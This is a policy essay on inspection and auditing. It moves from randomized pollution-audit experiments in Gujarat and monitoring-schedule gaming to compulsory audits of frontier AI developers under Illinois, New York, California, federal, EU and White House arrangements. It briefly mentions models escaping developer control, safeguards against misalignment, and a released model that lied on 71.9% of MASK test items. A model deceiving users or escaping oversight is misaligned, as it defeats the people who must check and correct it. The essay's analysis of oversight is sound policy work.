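These safeguards failed, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests should have cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The board believed the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board ignored the results, but the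 court refused.

### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The researchers and the board tried a new system in 2009 and 2010 on 233 randomly chosen plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, while another 240 stayed under the old one. For the first group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They also paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.

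Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. Auditors knew their readings might be repeated, but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

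Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees alone would achieve little, because an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks alone would be weak while plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the tests.

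Plants in both groups still knew when the auditor was coming. Only the re-checks were unannounced, and they were meant to check the auditors. The board received summaries of the auditors' accuracy, which did not give it enough information to punish any particular plant.

### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the pollution measured at the same chimneys and pipes.

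The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. If plants had cleaned their emissions only as much as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at the level most plants already emitted, the colleges' readings should have bunched there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring. A similar pattern revealed lenient restaurant inspectors in Las Vegas.

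Plants may also have caused some of the gap by cleaning up for the day of the audit and letting pollution rise again before the colleges arrived. But plants under the new system had the same notice, and their auditors reported far more violations.

| Gap between auditors' reports and re-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess readings just under the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
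| Excess readings that met the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

*Results for all pollutants, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. Points are percentage points.*

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

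The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Two findings suggest that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks both helped. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, although its timing wasn't randomised. And once the colleges started re-checking plants under the old system, auditors whose work there had recently been re-checked reported more accurately in that system too.

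### The effect on pollution

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. To keep the two experiments apart, they left out plants that had received extra government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new audit system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

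A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider the extreme readings genuine because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to about 60%, which could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, which were so far above the limit that even a large cut left them in violation. A checklist that recorded only whether each plant met the limit would not have shown most of the improvement.

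The board's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded. When it acted on a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at serious risk of these penalties, while a plant slightly above the limit had little reason to expect more than a letter.

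The reduction six months later is good evidence that plants complied between audits, since no audit was under way. But plants may still have expected auditors to report accurately in future, and the study followed them for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate an extra cost of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, though their data on plants' spending to reduce pollution were incomplete.

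3ie, one of the study's funders, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the board later adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the pairings (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). By the researchers' reasoning, the re-checks would also have to continue; otherwise, auditors could collect the fixed fee without taking any measurements.

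### Extra inspections at random

The same four researchers ran the second experiment at the same time, on the board's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The researchers randomly chose half of 960 plants for extra visits. According to the research network J-PAL, each chosen plant had one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Before the experiment, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections a year, and around 40% of plants received fewer than the rules prescribed.

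Plants that received the extra visits complied only slightly more. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports estimates for plants that did not also receive a reminder letter.

| | Ordinary inspections | Change with extra inspections | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit | 59.5% | +2.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Pollution, in standard deviations | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

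The letters, which reminded plants of their duty to meet the limits, had no significant effect either. Forgetfulness was apparently not the problem.

The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment, and they treated plants with similar readings alike in both groups, so the explanation is probably not that they ignored the additional reports.

Duflo and colleagues instead think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The board already concentrated its own visits on the likely worst offenders. They estimate that half of all plants would receive less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so they mostly reached plants with smaller violations, which the board seldom punished.

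The supplement gives an example of a plant the board did pursue. Inspectors visited the plant in September 2008, and four months later the board ordered it to close. The plant installed pollution controls within 16 days. After two more inspections, the board ordered it to close again in May 2009. The plant changed its production process, and the board lifted the order in June.

After any given step, the board dropped the matter about 83% of the time. The estimates imply that it did so roughly 70% of the time even when the last reading was more than five times the limit. In a later presentation, Pande and Ryan (2023) criticise Indian environmental regulation for relying on large, infrequent penalties. If a moderate violation almost never leads to a penalty, doubling inspections leaves the expected penalty close to zero.

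### What inspectors should be free to decide

The researchers modeled how the board picks plants and how plants respond, so they could compare its choices with random assignment. They estimate that an inspection the board assigns itself reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. OSHA could have prevented more injuries by choosing workplaces better, whereas the Gujarat board was already using its officials' knowledge to choose plants.

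Random inspections reduced injuries in California, but the regulator chose workplaces only from dangerous industries, so the inspections were already partly targeted. Managers there may also have had faults that were simple to correct, whereas a plant in Gujarat that wanted to comply often had to buy and run expensive equipment.

The result is a reason not to choose plants purely at random. It provides little evidence on whether to choose dates at random, because the trial never compared predictable with unpredictable dates. A regulator can inspect its dirtiest plants ten times a year and still pick the dates at random, so that each plant's chance of inspection stays constant from day to day but differs between plants.

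Regulators also have reason to inspect some plants that look clean. Duflo and colleagues found that the board's information about pollution was poor, so it probably overlooked some serious polluters. A regulator could choose a small share of its visits at random, to find polluters it is missing and to keep other plants at some risk of inspection.

Inspectors can follow a fixed checklist and still have discretion over which plants to visit. The evidence from Gujarat favours letting knowledgeable officials choose the plants, but it gives no reason to let them choose what to record. The private auditors who had that freedom in practice used it to help their clients. Kenya's clinic inspections combined a fixed checklist with targeting by returning sooner to clinics with low scores, though a formula of this kind cannot use suspicions or tips that the scores don't include.

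A precise checklist item does not prevent false reporting either. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, even though the limit left nothing to interpret. Precise rules seemed to work better in nursing homes, but payroll records there provided an independent check. In Gujarat, the precise limit became useful once someone else repeated the measurements.

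### Air monitors that run one day in six

Official air monitors in many American cities take readings every sixth day on a fixed schedule, so local governments and businesses can know long in advance which days will be monitored. Under the Clean Air Act, an area whose readings are too high risks being out of compliance with federal standards.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare the air around these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly dirtier when the monitors were off. Because the six-day monitoring cycle moves through every day of the week, cleaner air at weekends can't explain the difference.

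Zou attributes the gap to brief reductions in pollution on monitored days. The reductions were largest when pollution was high and the city was most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask people and firms to pollute less, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions.

The satellite readings cover an area rather than a single chimney, so they cannot prove that a particular factory changed its schedule. The American Economic Association, which published the study, highlights large gaps in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. It reports that counties in the top tenth for gap size tend to have more wood-product manufacturing and mining.

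A firm that cleans up only on known monitoring dates, like the one in the opening worked example, also biases the official record. Suppose one day in six is monitored, and pollution is 10 units on those days and 12 on the others. The official average is 10, but the true average is about 11.7. More years of readings on the same schedule would not correct this 1.7-unit understatement.

### Measuring every day

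If the regulator chose monitoring days at random and kept them secret, polluters could not shift their emissions to unmonitored days, and the readings would give a fair average over time. However, most lapses would still go undetected, and the schedule would be difficult to hide from the people who run the monitor.

A firm that is monitored continuously cannot move its pollution to unwatched days. Continuous monitoring also allows smaller penalties to deter violations. In the worked example, one random inspection a year deterred the firm only if the penalty exceeded $52,000. If the regulator detects every week's lapse, any penalty above the $1,000 the firm saves that week is enough. This would suit a regulator that, like Gujarat's, hesitates to use its harshest penalties.

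Better data can also help inspectors decide where to go. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of pollution control in China, found that after the central government introduced real-time air monitors, local officials took more action against firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied continuous monitoring alongside a pilot market in permits to emit particles. A permit market needs frequent readings because each additional unit of pollution has a price, even at the moderate levels that the Gujarat board seldom punished.

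Continuous measurement works only if the monitor stays on and reads accurately. Mu, Rubin and Zou (*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, 2021) looked for American monitors that stopped recording at convenient times. One in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer readings on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating a missing reading as a bad one, but an honest operator would then sometimes be penalised for a broken monitor.

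The operator may also have reasons to please the people it monitors. In China, private companies run monitoring stations in cities assigned to them, and the assignments seem unrelated to the cities' characteristics. Yet *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a conference paper, finds that some cities signed other contracts with the company that ran their monitors, and that air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. It attributes the drop to cities winning over their monitors. Duflo and colleagues had warned that side payments could undermine an auditor's independence, and a city can influence a monitor it did not choose by offering it other business. Unannounced re-checks with separate equipment would make such arrangements riskier, as long as neither the city nor the operator paid for the re-checks.

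## Frontier AI developers: the audits that exist and the audits the law requires

In December 2026, frontier AI developers in the United States can still choose whether to let outsiders audit their safety practices. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Congress is considering a stricter federal bill. The European Commission can already evaluate models itself, and several developers have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Neither the Illinois law nor the audit sections of the federal bill include rules on unannounced visits.

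### Audits by private agreement

Most outsiders who assess frontier models work from public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer opens its records, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer then has a good deal of influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. In practice, the developer gets as much notice as it wants, and a bad result has no set consequence.

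In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, people from an outside organization who work inside the developer, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

Unlike a yearly auditor, an evaluator who is always in the building can see ordinary working days without announcing a visit. But the company decides how much to show her, and no law requires either company to keep its pledge.

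### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

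From 2028, each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

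The developer must hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. The experiment in Gujarat removed that choice by assigning auditors at random.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test models. It also does not regulate advance notice of visits. The developer will normally know when the auditor is coming because it hires the auditor and arranges the reading room, but the two could agree on surprise visits.

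The audit mostly checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote. Unlike an inspector of American seafood plants, the auditor does not have to judge whether that framework is good enough. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get a clean report.

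Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A bad report does not trigger a second audit or a deadline for fixing problems. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

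Between audits, developers must send the agency summaries, normally every three months, of their own assessments of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries arrive more often than audit reports, but developers write them themselves.

### New York and California

Neither New York nor California requires developers to be audited, as the law firm Cooley points out. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois. A new state office will oversee the companies, and a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently and help the office review the frameworks. This could give the state some expertise of its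 own, although a review of published frameworks mainly shows what companies have promised.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, auditors must register from 2029 before they can sell audits of an AI company's compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

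SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of government-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations. A developer might hire one because an audit can help reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm. But the developer decides whether and when to hire one.

Nine days later, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing these verification organizations on site at frontier developers. Doing so would make something like the Anthropic and OpenAI pledges a public requirement.

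### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than any of the state laws. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the bill, and that OpenAI has endorsed its independent audits. As of late November, however, none of the federal proposals for compulsory audits had become law, according to a summary in *United States* of a post by Tam.

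The first of the bill's two layers is a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Auditors would again check whether the company had followed its own framework, but they would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder to pass with a weak one.

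The second layer covers only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the department. The organization would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, and the bill defines adequate to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

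The standard is very unlike a checklist, because two competent verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it passes. The bill reduces this problem somewhat by requiring verifiers to submit their benchmarks and methods for approval before they get a licence.

Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. After a regular report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough.

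The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a finding or check a repair. This is the closest the American texts get to an unannounced audit, because a developer could not predict when the order would come. The developer might still know about the visit in advance, because the department could address the order to the developer, and even a verifier who received it directly would have to ask the developer for access.

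Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the bill as embedding evaluators in the companies. The bill requires "ongoing assessment", but its verification section does not require anyone to work on site.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The verification section penalizes failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access or misreporting the company's actions. A developer that answers on time but rejects a recommendation does not clearly break that section.

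The bill is much tougher when danger is imminent. In that case, the verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This resembles the power to close a kitchen that has no drinkable water, but catastrophic risk is far harder to establish.

A verifier that approved inadequate precautions could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, and the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

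If the bill passed, it might replace much of the Illinois system. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state designates, if that law requires equivalent reporting and independent audits.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel.

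The office can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including its source code. The request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the company knows about the evaluation in advance. Evaluations don't happen at fixed intervals, and a company with good documentation and no warnings against it might never be evaluated.

If the Commission finds a breach, it can ask the company to correct it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to the model.

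The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the EU's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Under a 2019 EU regulation on product safety, those powers include unannounced inspections of a company's premises. These powers cover the rules for the finished product, but not the separate duties that apply to the underlying model.

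### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though the White House has considered making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

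The companies and the administration agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December (*CNA's US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday (2026)*). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, including controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

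External audits under the accord could therefore begin a year before those in Illinois. But the published milestones do not specify what auditors may see, how often they must report or how much notice they must give. A company that misses a deadline or gets a bad report faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no legal penalty.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | When | After a bad result |
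|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | The act and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Redacted report published; attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts | Duties for general-purpose models | No fixed interval; advance request | Corrections, withdrawal, fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
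| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditor, if the developer wants one | State law | Developer decides | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | State office, with a research centre | Developers' published frameworks | No audit required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the act |
| FRONTIER bill: yearly audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Developer's own framework | Yearly | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the act |
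| FRONTIER bill: verification | Licensed verifier hired by the developer | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every 6 months, plus extra assessments on order | Recommendations; suspension if danger is imminent |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Model safety, in general terms | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Embedded outside evaluators | Terms agreed with the company | Continuous presence | No legal penalty |

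*Arrangements as of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.*

### Four levels of assurance

In the table, "audit" covers anything from reading a company's documents to having full access to its computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the auditor has limited time, looks mainly at one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The best current audits reach this level. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The fourth involves continuous verification thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

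Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before its staff start using it. An auditor at the first level might read the test results the company gives her. At the second level, she might also interview the testers and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the model. To rule out deception, she would have to establish that the company had no undisclosed models, perhaps by accounting for all the computing power it had used.

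Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they accept that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. The compulsory audits in Illinois do not match any one level exactly. They examine the company's controls, as second-level audits do, but the act guarantees auditors access only to materials.

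The proposal's executive summary recommends checking what changes quickly more often than what changes slowly. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, and would conduct a further review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing things, such as how a model responds to users. Because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse once those assumptions stopped being true. The summary does not discuss notice or recommend surprise visits.

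A developer can foresee a review prompted by a release as easily as a yearly inspection, because it picks the release date. Continuous monitoring doesn't have this weakness if the developer cannot choose what the monitoring software records.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own tests, widen the audit when something looks wrong, and keep companies from gaming the criteria. Such audits would be less consistent than ones based on a fixed list, but companies could not prepare only for the listed items. Because someone has to check the auditors' judgement, the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess or certify AI systems and might gain business from the proposal.

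### The case for internal audit

An internal audit function is a team of employees who check their company's risk management. To keep some independence, they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that such a team could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

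Internal auditors avoid several difficulties that external auditors face. They can arrive at short notice, follow a project for months and read confidential files without raising fears of a leak outside the company. An external auditor who visits once a year could also use the internal auditors' records to learn what happened between visits.

The obvious weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays them and decides their promotions. Staff may also try harder on whatever the auditors are examining, as teams in large accounting firms did. And a board that badly wants to release a model may overrule the auditors without anyone outside the company finding out.

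The new rules combine internal and external checks. The Illinois auditor must assess a developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. Employees who work on critical safety incidents must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and directors must see these reports at least quarterly unless a report accuses one of them. The accord asks for an internal team as well as an outside auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes an internal audit function or an equivalent.

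### Objections to compulsory audits

The cost of regulation raises a concern about competition. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaigning organization in Washington, co-wrote a paper warning of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. These are rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The thresholds in Illinois and in the federal bill largely address this concern. An audit that cost $5 million, a generous estimate, would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois requires to have one. A rival approaching the threshold would still have to prepare for an audit.

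A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and developers compete to hire those who do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Lawmakers have responded by delaying the audit requirements. Illinois's takes effect in 2028, and the federal duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a year after the department had licensed one able to take on a client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their expertise or subcontract specialized work.

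Time may not be enough, because a shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. If only three organizations could do the work, a regulator would hesitate to revoke a licence. But if the field grows quickly, firms without the necessary skill may sell cheap reports, as many of Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

Audits may also become a formality. Bogen's concern is what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Outside testers, she says, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Illinois act is open to this criticism because its auditor measures a company against the company's own promises, and a bad report has no automatic consequences. The federal bill addresses the problem better, through minimum requirements, follow-up opinions and emergency orders, though the gap for rejected recommendations remains. The accord hardly addresses it yet.

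Her organization's paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may overlook civil rights. That description fits the audits in Illinois and in the bill. Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, but broader audits need more auditors with more kinds of expertise, which makes the shortage worse.

Developers have good reason to worry that an auditor's notes could help a competitor, or that details of their security could help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarize material that outsiders may not read.

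An auditor who may not copy documents or take notes will find it hard to prove later what she saw, and a second auditor will find it hard to check her work. The Illinois act lets developers impose such restrictions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and does not expressly require the restrictions to be reasonable. The federal bill, by contrast, requires that restrictions on verifiers be "narrowly tailored" and that verifiers' reports describe any material limit on what they could see.

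Companies may also fear how regulators will use an honest report. Cooley warns that audits could become "roadmaps for regulators" and supply evidence for lawsuits, and it advises developers to consider how legal privilege applies to them. Illinois exempts unredacted reports and auditors' notes from public-records requests, which keeps them from the public but not from the attorney general. Protecting companies from enforcement as well might make them more candid, but a bad report would then have even less effect.

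## Which conditions for a lasting effect hold at AI developers

No frontier developer has gone through several years of compulsory audits, so nobody can yet measure whether such audits keep a developer compliant afterwards. The next best evidence comes from other industries, where inspections had lasting effects only under certain conditions. Several of these conditions hold for routine security work at AI developers, but fewer hold for the decision to release a model, where the most money is at stake.

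### Rules an auditor can score

In American nursing homes, citations led to lasting changes mainly where the rule was precise. Many of the promises in AI developers' safety frameworks are less precise. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives several examples collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these promises.

One dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two auditors who agreed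 on the facts could still give opposite scores because they interpreted the requirement differently.

A numerical limit does not always settle whether a developer has complied. xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. One result just under a limit proves nothing, but Gujarat's pollution readings show why auditors should repeat the test themselves.

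Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But few such standards exist for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues call the standards for working with outside assessors "nascent". The first auditors will therefore have to turn vague promises into items they can score. This is easy for duties that can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a test machine can reach the public internet.

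### Whether the items prevent the harm

The checklist at Jensen Farms left out the precautions that mattered most. A regulator can find such gaps by comparing audit scores with later harm, if the harm is common enough. Researchers could test whether OSHA inspections reduced injuries because the dangerous workplaces OSHA selected had enough of them.

The harms that AI laws aim to prevent are too rare to show whether a checklist works. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and a new checklist halves that chance. The chance of ten years without any accident is about 36% without the checklist and 60% with it, so a regulator would learn very little about the checklist from a decade without accidents. A randomised trial would not help either, because moderate effects were hard to detect in the Danish hospital trial with 23 hospitals, and there are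 far fewer frontier developers.

Regulators could count near misses instead, such as attempts to copy a model without permission. But a developer that improves its logs will record more of them, just as factories recorded more injuries after OSHA penalised poor record-keeping. For now, the case for most checklist items has to rest on engineering arguments, which are strong for some items. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Limiting who can access the weights clearly reduces that risk, though nobody can say by how much.

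### Duties that suit a checklist audit

| Duty | What an auditor could check | How it can lapse | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on model weights | Who could copy the weights on a given day, and whether their job required it | Staff change jobs and keep their old permissions | Yes |
| Isolation of test environments | Whether test machines could reach outside systems | Engineers set up each new test differently | Yes |
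| Incident logs | Whether incidents found in other records are in the log, with the right dates | Busy staff stop recording minor incidents | Yes, if independent records exist |
| Adherence to a published safety framework | Whether each promised test and approval came before the release | Managers skip steps to meet a deadline | Partly |
| Whether a model is safe | No agreed list of items | The answer changes with the model and its uses | No |

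An auditor can use a checklist to score the steps in a safety framework, but not always the judgements. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated a mode of Gemini 3, raising that mode's score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. With access to Google's records, an auditor could establish which model customers were using and when each evaluation took place, but a checklist would not show whether the evaluations were good enough.

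A company can also make its framework easier to comply with. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law and left its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. She expects an auditor would find that the company had followed the legal document, because it requires little. She would prefer independent experts to write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as they do for US corporate accounting. She cites an opposing argument from Dean Ball, that AI changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. His objection is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities, which new models soon make outdated, and weaker for access controls and isolation, which every new model needs.

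### Lapses between visits and the timing of audits

Much of a developer's security work can lapse between visits, as hand washing can in a restaurant. An engineer may give a colleague access to a model for one urgent job and forget to withdraw it. But computers can record changes to access automatically, whereas nobody logs how often a cook washes his hands. Whether an audit is announced therefore matters less where the records are complete and staff cannot alter them.

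Developers' practices also change too quickly for yearly auditors to track. California's workplace inspections may have reduced injuries for five years partly because guards and railings stayed in place. A developer, by contrast, may replace its test environments, training methods and safety team within months. An honest developer could pass an audit in January and be breaking the same rule in July because its engineers have rebuilt the system the auditor examined.

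The condition of unpredictable timing is largely unmet at AI developers, because they can foresee both yearly audits and reviews tied to a release. Releases are still useful triggers for an audit, since staff are under the most pressure to skip steps just before them. But a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before announcing it, so a regulator that waits for the announcement may act too late.

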